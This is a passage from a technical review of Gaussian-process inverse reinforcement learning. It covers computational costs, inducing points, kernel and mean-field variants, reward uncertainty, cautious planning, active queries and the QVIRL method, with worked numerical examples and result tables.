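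Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, reply that this reasoning would also make ordinary Gaussian processes learn nearly flat functions, which they do not do in practice. The best overall variance itself depends on the data. If K̂ is the covariance matrix for an overall variance of 1 and y holds the observed outputs, substituting the best variance into the complexity penalty gives, without the noise,

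½N log(yᵀK̂⁻¹y / N) + ½ log |K̂|.

Because the penalty depends on y, it still reflects how well the kernel fits the data. For two points with outputs of 0.5 and −0.5, the penalty is −1.39 if the points are uncorrelated and 0.09 if their correlation is 0.9, so the uncorrelated kernel is better. If both outputs are 0.5, the penalties are −1.39 and −2.86, so the correlated kernel is better. Whether the marginal likelihood favours correlation therefore depends on the data.

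This corrects the explanation, but the curve is still jagged. Wilson and colleagues accept that the marginal likelihood can be a poor guide to generalisation, and suggest remedies such as pre-training the network, penalising large weights, or maximising a conditional version of the marginal likelihood. Small data sets are a particular concern, and *Meta-learning Adaptive Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes for Molecular Property Prediction* (2022) notes that a deep kernel can overfit while its complexity penalty stays low.

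The reply also depends on y being fixed data, whereas in IRL the algorithm sets the corresponding rewards û and can shrink them along with the kernel. DGP-IRL has one advantage over a deep kernel with an unrestricted network because its KL term penalises latent maps that are unlikely under its Gaussian-process prior. None of these regression studies tested a reward model, so it is unclear how much protection this penalty provides.

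### Why not add more layers?

Adding many more than two layers may not help. Duvenaud and colleagues found in 2014 that deep Gaussian processes tend to degenerate as layers are added. *State-space deep Gaussian processes with applications* (2021) summarises their finding that sampled functions become flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps. *How Deep Are Deep Gaussian Processes?* (2017) proves that with enough composed layers the samples are approximately constant, and *Support Collapse of Deep Gaussian Processes with Polynomial Kernels* (2025) addresses a related collapse for polynomial kernels.

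The flat regions and jumps follow from the chain rule. With one input and one latent feature per layer, the slope of the whole function is the product of the slopes of its layers. If each layer's slope has a standard Gaussian distribution, the root-mean-square slope of the whole function is 1 for any number of layers, but its typical size, measured by the geometric mean, is 0.53 for one layer, 0.28 for two and 0.002 for ten. With many layers, most of the function is therefore almost flat, and a few very steep places account for the rest of the variation.

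With several latent features, depth also removes directions of variation, which *Characterizing Deep Gaussian Processes via Nonlinear Recurrence Systems* (2020) describes as a loss of degrees of freedom in the deeper layers. If a layer maps two states to the same point, no later layer can separate them, so they get the same reward. Merging states helps in Binary world, where all four-blue patterns should map to the same point. In other tasks, it may remove a distinction that the demonstrations never tested but that matters on a new map.

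Duvenaud and colleagues proposed giving every layer the original features as additional inputs. *Doubly Stochastic Variational Inference for Deep Gaussian Processes* (2017) instead gives the inner layers a linear prior mean, so that by default each one passes its inputs on and the Gaussian process learns a correction. *Deep learning with differential Gaussian process flows* (2018) moves the inputs gradually through a continuous flow and reports no such degeneracy. These methods address the prior, but not the separate problem of losing uncertainty through independent or fixed layers. DGP-IRL has only two layers, so the degeneracy is a mild concern for it and mainly a reason not to add layers without other changes.

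Deep Gaussian-process rewards seem to have had few direct successors, but later reinforcement-learning work has applied the same tools to the environment's transitions. *Sample-efficient reinforcement learning using deep Gaussian processes* (2020) transforms states and actions through several Gaussian-process layers before predicting the next state. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) models transitions with a deep kernel whose network has two hidden layers of 32 units. One likely reason for modeling transitions rather than rewards is that an agent observes the next state directly, so these models have outputs to fit. For Bayesian IRL, Zhou and colleagues describe a simpler way to adapt a Gaussian-process reward, which keeps one layer and fits its kernel's parameters with a penalty on their absolute size.

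## Can it handle large or continuous state spaces?

GPIRL can handle thousands of states but not, in its original form, a robot arm or a car with continuous steering. Each time the optimiser evaluates the score, the algorithm must invert the kernel matrix K and solve the decision problem for the current reward. Inducing points make the inversion much faster but don't speed up solving the decision problem, which is the tighter limit on the size of the state space.

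### Two costs in every step

Levine and colleagues note that building K for n inducing points and d features takes time proportional to dn². Inverting K takes time proportional to n³. The matrix C, which holds the covariances between all states and the inducing points, grows only linearly with the number of states.

The algorithm solves the decision problem by substituting Q and V into each other until they stop changing. Each pass covers every state, action and possible next state. On a 32 × 32 grid with five actions that can each lead to five cells, one pass takes 25,600 multiplications. Each pass multiplies the remaining error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9, about 132 passes make the error a million times smaller.

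| Work per step, without constant factors | 1,024 inducing points | 128 inducing points |
|---|---|---|
| Inverting K | 1,074 million | 2.1 million |
| Covariances in K and C | 1.0 million | 0.15 million |
| Solving the decision problem | 3.4 million | 3.4 million |

Using 128 inducing points instead of all 1,024 states reduces the computation for matrix inversion by a factor of 512. Solving the decision problem then becomes the largest part of the computation, and it must be repeated at every optimization step. A fit with five restarts of 100 steps each requires solving it 500 times.

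Adding state variables makes the imbalance much worse. Dividing each variable into ten levels gives 10,000 states for four variables and 100 million for eight. A reward that depends on two features may still need only 128 inducing points, but the algorithm has to compute a value for each of the 100 million states.

### Where to place the inducing points

Levine and colleagues write that the minimum number of points needed to represent a reward depends on the reward's complexity, so that two well-placed points are enough for a reward with two constant regions. This requires a suitable kernel, such as the warped one, because the ordinary kernel's prediction returns to zero away from both points.

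The true regions are unknown in advance, so the inducing points have to cover the feature space. For example, if a driver avoids a lorry's blind spot at position 2 but doesn't mind positions 0 and 4, the true rewards at positions 0, 2 and 4 are 0, −1 and 0. If the only inducing points are at 0 and 4, the reward at position 2 is a weighted sum of the rewards at those two points, so setting both to their true value of zero also makes the blind spot's reward zero. With a feature weight of 1, a reward of −1 in the blind spot requires −3.7 at both inducing points, which gives the harmless positions a lower reward than the dangerous one. With a weight of 0.1, it requires −0.89 at both, so the fitted reward penalises all three positions almost equally.

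GPIRL uses the visited states plus some random ones, which tends to leave such gaps because the driver stays out of the blind spot and only a random point can fall there. If the blind spot makes up 1% of all states, the chance that at least one random point falls in it is 39% with 50 points and 87% with 200.

The rule also requires much more computation as demonstrations accumulate. Sixty-four highway demonstrations of 32 steps each can visit up to 2,048 different states, and inverting a matrix of that size takes 4,096 times as much work as inverting one for 128 points. Many of these points add little information, because a car that keeps its lane and speed passes through nearly identical states.

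A natural alternative is to add points one at a time, always choosing the state whose reward has the largest variance given the points so far. But that variance depends on the feature weights, which GPIRL learns only after fixing the points. If only two of 24 features matter, choosing points with equal weights would use most of them to cover variation in the irrelevant features.

Levine and colleagues suggest using methods from Gaussian-process regression to choose or optimise the inducing points automatically. Optimising their positions within GPIRL's own score would be risky, because the hyperparameter prior is justified only if the positions stay fixed. If the optimiser could move the points, it could raise the log-determinant term by pushing them together, or lower the trace penalty by pulling them apart, without explaining the expert's behaviour any better.

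### Keeping the variance that GPIRL drops

A better approximation could make the result less sensitive to gaps between inducing points. With the fully independent training conditional (FITC), which DGP-IRL uses for its latent features, the fit could give a low reward to a state far from every inducing point. But FITC ignores the covariance between states that the inducing points don't explain. In a district with no inducing points, it could therefore only lower each cell's reward separately, and evidence that one cell is bad would not lower the rewards of its neighbours.

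A variational approximation keeps the original Gaussian process as the model and uses the inducing points only to approximate its posterior. In regression, adding a point then never worsens the best available bound on the evidence. Moving the points also leaves the prior unchanged, so the objection to optimising their positions no longer applies.

Either approach increases the computation needed for the decision problem in IRL. The MaxEnt likelihood is not Gaussian, so the algorithm has to average it over many possible rewards, typically by sampling. It then has to solve the decision problem separately for each sampled reward. With ten samples, the bottom row of the table would rise from 3.4 million to 34 million. Bayesian methods that learn Q-values directly can avoid this repeated planning.

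### Continuous control without a full policy

Levine and Koltun removed the planning step by looking only at the neighbourhood of each demonstration. Their method applies to deterministic tasks with a fixed number of steps, where the starting state and the list of actions determine the whole path. Let a be the list of all actions on a demonstrated path and R(a) the total reward along it. The MaxEnt model gives the path the probability density

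P(a) = exp(R(a)) / ∫ exp(R(a′)) da′.

The integral covers every possible list of actions. Computing it exactly requires a policy for the whole state space, and the cost grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Levine and Koltun replace R near the demonstration with a quadratic function that has the same slope g and the same matrix of second derivatives H. The integral then has a closed form, and the log-likelihood becomes

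log P(a) ≈ ½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log |−H| − (m/2) log 2π,

where m is the number of action values in the list. If the demonstration lies near a peak of the total reward, H is negative definite and the opening term is at most zero. It reaches zero when the slope is zero, which means that no small change to the actions would improve the path. The determinant term is larger for a steeper peak.

Suppose the task is to choose one steering angle a, with a reward of −½c(a − b)². The slope is −c(a − b) and the second derivative is −c, so the formula becomes the log-density of a Gaussian with mean b and variance 1/c. If two demonstrations use angles of 0.9 and 1.1, the best fit has b = 1 and c = 100. The average angle shows what the driver aims for, and the spread shows how much small errors matter. The approximation is exact here because the reward is quadratic.

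Evaluating the formula directly takes time cubic in the product of path length and action dimension. Levine and Koltun reduced this to time linear in path length by also replacing the dynamics with a linear approximation along each path. The starting guess matters because the logarithm is undefined when a demonstration lies in a valley instead of on a peak. In the linear version of their method, they add an artificial reward term that curves downwards everywhere, double its weight until every demonstration lies on a peak, and then gradually remove it.

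#### A Gaussian-process reward with derivatives

The nonlinear version keeps GPIRL's kernel, priors and zero-variance approximation. The inducing points all lie on the demonstrated paths. Because the likelihood now depends on the slope and curvature of the reward, the algorithm needs derivatives of the kernel with respect to the features, and of the features with respect to states and actions.

This restricts the choice of features and kernels. The squared-exponential kernel has derivatives of every order, but the rougher kernel exp(−r) has a sharp corner at distance zero, which occurs wherever a path passes through its own inducing points. Levine and Koltun warn that the method is poorly suited to discontinuous features. A yes-or-no feature for "police within two car-lengths" has a slope of zero on both sides of the threshold, so it gives the algorithm almost nothing to learn from.

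The local method also does not need demonstrations to be globally optimal. Levine and Koltun give the example of a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly but follows a poor route. Their method learns from the turns and ignores the choice of route, whereas a method that assumes global optimality would have to find a reward that makes the route optimal. However, the local method also ignores a route chosen for good reason. If a driver goes the long way round a dangerous district, GPIRL lowers the district's reward, but the local method gets no evidence about the district, so the reward there comes from the kernel.

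#### How well it worked

Levine and Koltun tested both versions on navigation in a plane and on a simulated robot arm. The true reward had a peak surrounded by four pits. To score a learned reward, they found the best path under it and measured how much less true reward that path collected than the best path under the true reward. They averaged this loss over new starting states.

In the navigation task, the linear and Gaussian-process versions both converged to the correct policy from demonstrations that were only locally optimal. Standard MaxEnt on a grid did not, regardless of the number of demonstrations. The linear version needed fewer demonstrations than the Gaussian-process version when its features were 25 bump-shaped functions that could add up to the true reward. When the features for a two-link arm were just the coordinates of its tip, only the Gaussian-process version learned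 the reward.

They then increased the number of links from two to eight, which raises the state variables from four to sixteen. The learned rewards hardly deteriorated, and computing time grew moderately. The grid version of MaxEnt was already intractable with three links.

The driving test used a simulator with gas, brakes and steering as the actions. The Gaussian-process version learned three driving styles from sixteen 13-second human demonstrations. The next table compares the learned driving with new human drives from the same starting states. The times show how long the car was within two car-lengths of other cars, apparently added up over all drives.

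| Style | Driver | Average speed | Time behind others | Time in front of others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Learned | 158.1 km/h | 3.5 s | 12.5 s |
| | Human | 158.2 km/h | 3.5 s | 16.7 s |
| Evasive | Learned | 150.1 km/h | 7.2 s | 3.7 s |
| | Human | 149.5 km/h | 4.5 s | 2.8 s |
| Tailgater | Learned | 97.5 km/h | 111.0 s | 0.0 s |
| | Human | 115.3 km/h | 99.5 s | 7.0 s |

Levine and Koltun consider the learned statistics similar to the human ones. The three learned styles are clearly distinct, but some match the human driving better than others. The learned tailgater drives 15% slower than the human and never gets in front of another car. There was no true reward to compare with, so these figures measure how the car drives, not whether the learned reward is correct.

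### Why neural networks became the usual choice

A Gaussian process needs one kernel evaluation per inducing point to predict a reward. If the inducing points include every visited state, prediction slows with each new demonstration. A neural network has a fixed number of weights, so its prediction time doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations. Wulfmeier and colleagues gave this as an advantage of their network in 2015.

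Networks can also learn from raw observations. Suppose one bright pixel in an image marks a car. Moving the car changes two pixels, the one it leaves and the one it enters, however far it moves. A squared-exponential kernel with equal weights on all pixels therefore gives the images before and after a one-pixel move the same correlation as those before and after a move across the whole image. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, can learn to measure distances, but Wulfmeier and colleagues' network needed more demonstrations when it had to learn them.

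Switching to a neural network does not remove the computation needed for planning. Wulfmeier and colleagues still solved the decision problem for each new reward and backpropagated the same mismatch in visit counts to update the network's weights. Later adversarial methods reduce this computation by training a policy alongside the reward instead of solving the problem from scratch each time. For small problems with good features and few demonstrations, these advantages matter less, and a kernel remains a reasonable choice.

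### Kernel rewards for large populations

Mean-field games model very large populations in which each agent reacts to the distribution of all the others, such as the level of traffic, instead of to individual agents. *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi, 2025) places the reward for these games in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. This space contains all weighted sums of kernel functions centred on different points, together with their limits.

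Anahtarci and colleagues hold the population's distribution at its observed value during the fit, which reduces the problem to a single-agent decision problem with the MaxEnt equations. They prove that gradient ascent with a small enough step drives the gradient to zero. Because the demonstrations come from only one distribution, the kernel alone determines the reward under other distributions, such as different traffic conditions.

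In the paper's example, drivers choose between a main road and a longer alternative at four levels of congestion. The linear baseline adds separate terms for the state, the action and the population. By the paper's measure, the policy error was 0.10% with the kernel version, which has 12 parameters, and 11.60% with the baseline, which has 10. The table shows the share of drivers who take the main road.

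| Congestion | Expert | Linear reward | Kernel reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 85% | 73% | 85% |
| Light to medium | 70% | 67% | 70% |
| Medium to heavy | 45% | 58% | 45% |
| Heavy | 20% | 48% | 20% |

As in the police example, the linear reward fails because it gives the main road the same bonus at every level of congestion. Anahtarci and colleagues write that such a reward rules out a reversal of preference, but their figures show a slight one, with 52% choosing the alternative in heavy traffic. The alternative leads out of congestion more often, so its Q value can be higher even if its immediate reward is lower.

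The comparison is weak evidence of how well kernels generalise. Anahtarci and colleagues deliberately left state–action combinations out of the baseline, and they acknowledge that including them would have made a perfect fit trivial. With four states and two actions, only four probabilities are unknown, and the kernel model has enough parameters to reproduce any of them. The fit also used exact long-run averages of the expert's behaviour instead of a limited set of paths.

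Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, extend the approach to agents who maximise their average reward without discounting the future. Without a discount factor, repeated substitution of Q and V may not converge. They therefore subtract the part of the transition probabilities that all states and actions share. In their example, every action has a 20% chance of sending the agent to one of four states at random. Subtracting this part leaves probabilities that add up to 0.8, which acts as a discount factor. The subtracted part adds the same constant to every Q, so removing it does not change the policy.

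This requires at least one state that the agent can reach in a single step from anywhere, whatever action it takes. A four-state model can easily meet this condition, but a 32 × 32 grid with moves to neighbouring cells cannot.

Alkır and colleagues used a model of consumers who choose between two service providers. The largest error in any action probability was 0.065, but they did not compare this with a linear reward. Their expert always takes the same action in each state, whereas a MaxEnt policy gives every action some probability. No finite reward can therefore reproduce the expert exactly, and the fit keeps improving as the rewards grow. Part of the remaining error comes from stopping after 80,000 iterations. A Gaussian-process prior would give a finite optimum because it penalises large rewards.

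### A penalty in place of a prior

Kernel inverse optimisation works directly with continuous states and actions. *Scalable Kernel Inverse Optimization* (Long, Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the expert chooses each action by minimising a cost that is quadratic in the action and depends on the current state through a kernel. The fit penalises a candidate cost function by how much worse the expert's action is, under that function, than the best available action. A lower limit on the curvature of the cost excludes the trivial solution of zero cost everywhere.

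The algorithm needs no transition probabilities and does no planning. The learned cost must therefore include the future consequences of each action, which makes it closer to a negated Q function than to a reward. If the dynamics change, those consequences change, and the learned cost may no longer be useful.

Scale is still a problem, but now because of the number of demonstrated decisions. With 20,000 decisions, a standard solver needed up to 256 GB of memory. The optimisation uses most of this, since the kernel matrix has 400 million entries and takes only 3.2 GB at eight bytes each. Long and colleagues instead update the variables for a small batch of decisions at a time, holding the rest fixed, and they state that this provably converges to the same solution. They also report better results than existing imitation-learning methods on complex continuous control tasks when data are scarce.

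The penalty in such methods is closely related to a Gaussian-process prior. Take a function f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), with one kernel function centred on each of n points. Its squared norm in the kernel's space is αᵀKα. The values of f at the n points are u = Kα, so α = K⁻¹u and

‖f‖² = αᵀKα = uᵀK⁻¹u.

GPIRL's term −½uᵀK⁻¹u is therefore a penalty of ½‖f‖². For a fixed kernel, maximizing the MaxEnt likelihood with this penalty gives the same reward as GPIRL's MAP estimate.

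By the representer theorem, the best penalised function is a sum of kernels centred on the points where the loss evaluates it. In Long and colleagues' work, these points are the demonstrated states. GPIRL's MaxEnt likelihood also depends on the rewards of states the expert could have visited but did not, so an exact fit needs a kernel centred on every state that could affect the Q values. GPIRL therefore needs an inducing-point approximation even when there are few demonstrations.

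The equivalence no longer holds when the kernel has to be learned. In the example with nine choices out of ten, the likelihood and the norm penalty add up to −4.1 for uncorrelated rewards with β = 1. Raising β to 100 nearly eliminates the penalty and improves the total to −3.3, so an optimiser would keep raising β until the penalty no longer constrained the reward. In GPIRL, the log-determinant term subtracts 4.6 for the same change, which more than cancels the gain. Without that term, the analyst has to choose the kernel and the strength of the penalty some other way, for example by testing predictions on held-out demonstrations. In their examples, Anahtarci and colleagues and Alkır and colleagues use fixed kernel widths of 0.5 and 0.9, so their methods do not learn which features matter.

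A penalised fit also gives no variance, so when it predicts a reward of zero, it doesn't show whether the state has strong evidence of zero reward or is unlike anything in the demonstrations. One could compute a variance by applying the Gaussian-process formula to the same kernel, but it would measure uncertainty only under the probability model that the penalty was meant to replace.

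## How much uncertainty about the reward does it report?

GPIRL returns a single reward function. Its Gaussian process could also give a variance for the reward of every state, but that variance leaves out much of the uncertainty that remains after the demonstrations. Later methods keep more of this uncertainty, and some use it to plan cautiously or to choose questions for the expert.

### What a full posterior would contain

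A full posterior is a probability distribution over everything the algorithm doesn't know, which in GPIRL means the rewards r at all states, the rewards u at the inducing points and the hyperparameters θ:

P(r, u, θ | D) ∝ P(D | r) P(r | u, θ) P(u | θ) P(θ).

GPIRL replaces u and θ with their most probable values and sets the conditional variance of r to zero during the fit. Levine and colleagues give the formula for that variance, so a user can compute it after the fit, but GPIRL makes no other part of the uncertainty available.

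If one inducing value is held fixed and β and the feature weight are both 1, the conditional variance of the reward at distance d from the inducing point is 1 − exp(−d²). The variance is zero at the inducing point, as if someone had measured the reward there, and rises to 0.63 at distance 1 and 0.98 at distance 2, close to the prior variance of 1.

The example with nine choices out of ten shows how wrong this can be. If A and B are uncorrelated inducing points with prior variance 1, the choices reduce the variance of the gap between their rewards from 2 to about 0.55. The choices carry no information about the sum of the rewards, so its variance stays at 2. The reward of A is half the sum plus half the gap, so its variance is (2 + 0.55)/4, or about 0.64. The table shows the effect on a new state that is close to A and far from B.

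| Distance from A | Variance with A's reward held fixed | Variance with A's reward uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The error is largest near the inducing points, where GPIRL would appear most certain. Even observing unlimited choices could not reduce the variance of A's reward below 0.5, because behaviour gives no information about the overall level of the rewards. Uncertainty about that level is often harmless, since changing it shifts the rewards of A and B together. A planner therefore needs the covariances between rewards as well as their individual variances.

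The reported variance is even less reliable because GPIRL adds random states to the inducing points. Suppose one of them is a state that no action can reach and that resembles no other state. The demonstrations contain no evidence about its reward, so the correct variance is 1, but the formula gives zero. Adding more such points lowers the reported uncertainty for the map as a whole without any new evidence. More demonstrations through the same states change the reported variance only if they alter the kernel.

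A wrong feature weight can hide even more uncertainty. In the earlier rain example, every demonstration came from a dry road, and the feature weight was 0.01. Suppose that a weight of 1 is equally plausible. For driving fast in the wet, the kernel with the small weight predicts a reward of 0.995 with a variance of 0.01, while the kernel with a weight of 1 predicts 0.61 with a variance of 0.63. Averaging over both kernels gives a variance of 0.36, made up of the average variance (0.32) and the disagreement between the two means (0.04). GPIRL reports a variance of only 0.01 because it uses the small weight alone, even though the expert never had a chance to respond to rain.

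### Planning cautiously and asking for help

Levine and colleagues proposed two uses for the variance but tested neither. One is a "conservative" policy that avoids regions where the reward is uncertain. The other is to tell the expert which states have high variance and need more demonstrations.

The return is a sum of rewards, so its expected value depends only on their means. A planner that maximises expected return therefore ignores the variance, however accurate that variance is, and making the planner cautious requires changing its objective. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) makes this point. It infers a distribution over rewards from a designer's imperfect reward function, then looks for trajectories that do well under the worst plausible reward.

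In an earlier example, an agent in a state with a known reward of −1 preferred unfamiliar states because their predicted rewards were closer to zero. Subtracting one standard deviation from each prediction can reverse that preference. A state two units away has a mean of −0.14 and a standard deviation of 0.99, so it scores −1.13, below the known −1, and the agent stays where it is. *Inverse Reward Design* regards staying put under high variance as desirable. This is a sensible default for a robot that can wait for instructions, but it can also keep an agent in a state it knows to be bad.

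The covariances between rewards also matter. If a path crosses four cells whose rewards each have a variance of 1, the total has a standard deviation of 2 if the rewards are independent and 4 if all four cells share the same unknown reward. *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) uses one uncertain weight for each terrain type, so cells of the same type share an unknown reward. Its robot avoids water because the demonstrations contained too little information about it. The reward is linear, so this does not test a Gaussian process.

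The proposal to request demonstrations at high-variance states should be amended so that each demonstration starts in a neighboring state, where the expert can choose whether to enter the uncertain one. An action carries little or no evidence about the reward of the state in which the expert takes it, so a demonstration that starts inside the uncertain state is a poor way to learn that state's reward.

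Researchers on active IRL, in which the algorithm chooses which demonstrations to request, have mostly used other criteria. According to *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Lopes and colleagues were the first to study active IRL, and their method asked about states where the expert's action was hard to predict. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (2018) found that such queries significantly sped up learning across 200 simulated runs with a model of the expert's subgoals. But an action can be hard to predict only because two routes are equally good, in which case asking about it teaches the algorithm nothing.

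*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes learning the reward from learning a good policy. To learn the reward, the algorithm should choose the starting state whose demonstration is expected to reduce the entropy of the reward posterior most. For a good policy, some uncertainty is not worth removing, such as the exact reward of lava that any sensible policy avoids. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) aims for a good policy, using a criterion called ActiveVaR. The method estimates how much the current policy could plausibly lose from each starting state, requests a demonstration where that loss is largest, and stops when the loss falls below a safety threshold.

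### A distribution over the inducing rewards

All these criteria need a posterior, which GPIRL does not provide. Qiao and Beling's Laplace approximation gives a Gaussian prediction for new states, but DGP-IRL uses point masses, which remove the uncertainty again. Dilkas set out to fix this in GPIRL itself, asking whether such a model could be used to identify where it is unreliable.

Dilkas's version keeps the variance that GPIRL drops and fits a Gaussian distribution q(u), with mean μ, by maximising

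E[log P(D | r)] − KL(q(u) ‖ P(u)).

Each term of the log-likelihood, Q(s, a) − V(s), contains the immediate reward r(s) and the values of later states. Computing the expected immediate reward requires only μ, but the values are nonlinear functions of all the rewards, so the algorithm must average them over the distribution. The kernel's hyperparameters are still single values, so the problem with the rain feature remains.

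Dilkas's experiments were small. One had three states, with one action demonstrated up to three times in each of two states, and another had ten states. The fitted covariances could distinguish clear demonstrations from noisy ones, but not a small number of demonstrations from a large number. A correct posterior would do both, and its variance for the gap would fall from about 0.55 to 0.10 if the expert chose A 90 times out of 100 instead of nine out of ten. Dilkas also fitted the kernel's overall variance, and its changes between data sets may have masked the effect of the number of demonstrations. In any case, an uncertainty estimate that does not change with the amount of evidence is a weak basis for deciding when to stop asking questions.

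### Inferring Q-values first

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, moved the Gaussian process from the rewards to the Q-values. Their method, QVIRL, assumes that the expert picks action a with probability proportional to exp(b Q*(s, a)). Q* is the return from taking a and then acting optimally, and b measures how consistently the expert chooses well. The reward follows from the Bellman equation in one step:

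R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ E[max Q*(s′, a′)], with the maximum over next actions a′.

GPIRL has to solve the decision problem to get Q from a reward. QVIRL avoids this planning by computing the reward from Q.

A neural network called the encoder outputs a mean, a standard deviation σ and an embedding e for every state and action. The embedding is a short list of numbers (four in most of the experiments). The covariance between two Q-values is σσ′k(e, e′), where k is a squared-exponential (RBF) kernel. This defines a Gaussian process over Q-values in continuous spaces. For small discrete problems, the distribution is an ordinary multivariate Gaussian.

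The covariance is essential for recovering the reward. Suppose Q*(s, a) and the value of the next state both have a variance of 1, and γ = 0.9. If they are independent, the reward has a variance of 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. If their correlation is 0.9, the reward's variance is 1.81 − 1.62 = 0.19. In that case, a model that ignored the covariance would overstate the variance almost tenfold.

#### Approximating the maximum

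The maximum of several Gaussian variables is not Gaussian, so Bajgar and colleagues approximate it with Clark's 1961 method, which takes the maximum of two variables at a time and replaces each result with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance. For two independent Q-values with mean 0 and variance 1, the maximum has a mean of 0.564 and a variance of 0.68. Adding a third such Q-value gives a mean of 0.848, compared with an exact value of 0.846.

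A simpler option uses the distribution of the action with the highest mean. In the example with two actions, this gives a mean of 0 instead of 0.564, which makes the inferred reward about 0.51 too high when γ = 0.9. Bajgar and colleagues found that the simpler option worked well in most cases, because one action is usually clearly the best, and they recommend it as a starting point for anyone reimplementing the method.

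QVIRL also has to average the expert's action probabilities over the uncertain Q-values. It approximates this average by shrinking each gap between Q-values according to the gap's variance. For the earlier pair of options, with means 2 apart and independent variances of 1, the approximation gives a probability of 83%, close to the true average of about 82%.

The training loss is the negative log of these averaged probabilities, summed over the demonstrated actions, plus the KL divergence of the inferred rewards from their prior. On Lunar Lander and the highway, the prior is a Gaussian process with one length-scale per feature, much like GPIRL's, and the algorithm learns a single value for each of the prior's hyperparameters.

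Averaging separately for each action treats the Q-values as if the expert drew new ones for every decision, so repeated choices narrow the distribution less than they should. With two options, b = 1 and 90 choices of A out of 100, minimising this loss gives the gap between their Q-values a variance of 0.87, when the correct value is about 0.10. Even with unlimited choices in the same proportion, the variance would still be 0.81.

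#### Checking the posterior against sampling

Bajgar and colleagues compared QVIRL with ValueWalk, a slow method that draws samples from the true posterior, on 100 random 8 × 8 gridworlds, each with five demonstrations of five steps. The third method in the table, AVRIL (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021, *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*), learns a distribution over rewards but only a point estimate of the Q-values.

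| | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards inside the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Expert's action probabilities inside the 90% interval | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Log-density of the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's predicted policy | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

AVRIL is badly overconfident, while QVIRL's intervals contain the true reward almost exactly as often as they should. This test is easier than it looks, because the researchers drew the true rewards from the prior. An algorithm that ignored the demonstrations and reported the prior would also cover 90% of them. If the prior's standard deviation is 3 and the scores are averages per state, that algorithm's log-density would be about −2.52, so the 25 demonstrated actions improved even ValueWalk's score only slightly. With these actions spread over 64 states, the expert also seldom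 repeats a decision, so the test would hardly reveal the drawback of averaging each action separately.

#### Does caution pay?

A small gridworld shows the intended behaviour. A shortcut to the goal crosses one cell of unknown reward, and the only demonstration is consistent with either taking the shortcut or going around. An agent that plans with the mean reward takes the shortcut, which has a Q-value of 8.0 against 5.2 for the detour. If it plans with the mean minus two standard deviations, it goes around because the shortcut's Q-value drops to 2.7.

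On the 100 random gridworlds, the benefit almost disappeared. The cautious policies in the next table maximise the average return over the worst 10% of rewards in the method's own posterior. Every policy is then scored using ValueWalk's posterior. Returns are scaled so that 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches the optimal policy for the true reward.

| Policy | True return | Average over the posterior | Worst 10% |
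|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean reward | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, cautious | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, mean reward | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, cautious | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |

Caution raised QVIRL's worst-case return by 0.7, well within the standard errors of about 3 to 4, and lowered its average return by 16.8. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that QVIRL represents the tails of the posterior less faithfully than its mean. Even with ValueWalk's samples, caution raised the worst-case return by only 2.2. Levine and colleagues' first proposal therefore works in an example designed to show it, but has not yet been shown to help more generally.

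#### Larger tasks and active queries

In Lunar Lander (a simulated spacecraft landing with eight state variables) and a highway simulator, QVIRL reached expert-like returns with fewer demonstrations than competing methods, and its results varied less between runs. The other methods matched it at 15 demonstrations in Lunar Lander and three in the highway simulator.

Learning from raw pixels with 20 demonstrations, QVIRL scored 19.7 in the Atari game Pong and 701 in Space Invaders. IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method without a posterior, scored 20.0 and 740. QVIRL predicted unseen expert actions much better, with a log-likelihood of −2.09 in Pong against −12.43 for IQ-Learn. The Atari prior needed a hand-built kernel that compares image patches and their motion, so part of the feature design was still done by hand.

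The second proposal, querying the expert where the model is unsure, worked better than caution. In gridworlds with up to 30 queries, QVIRL with the information-gain criterion nearly matched ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten queries. In Lunar Lander, information gain and ActiveVaR substantially outperformed random queries. But the candidate starting states in that test all came from expert data, so it did not cover queries about regions that experts avoid.

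QVIRL's uncertainty is also trained only where it has data. Bajgar and colleagues recommend adding transitions from other sources, such as trial runs of the learned policy, because the uncertainty matters most where the expert never goes. In continuous spaces the user must choose how heavily to weight the prior, so the reported variance depends partly on tuning. Halving that weight is roughly like counting every demonstrated action twice. The user must also supply b. In gridworld tests with the wrong b, assuming a slightly less consistent expert was safer than assuming a more consistent one. Some reward posteriors in a 3 × 3 grid were visibly skewed, which a Gaussian cannot represent. Outside gridworlds, sampling from the true posterior is too slow, so nobody has checked the calibration there.

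### Learning from a person's comparisons

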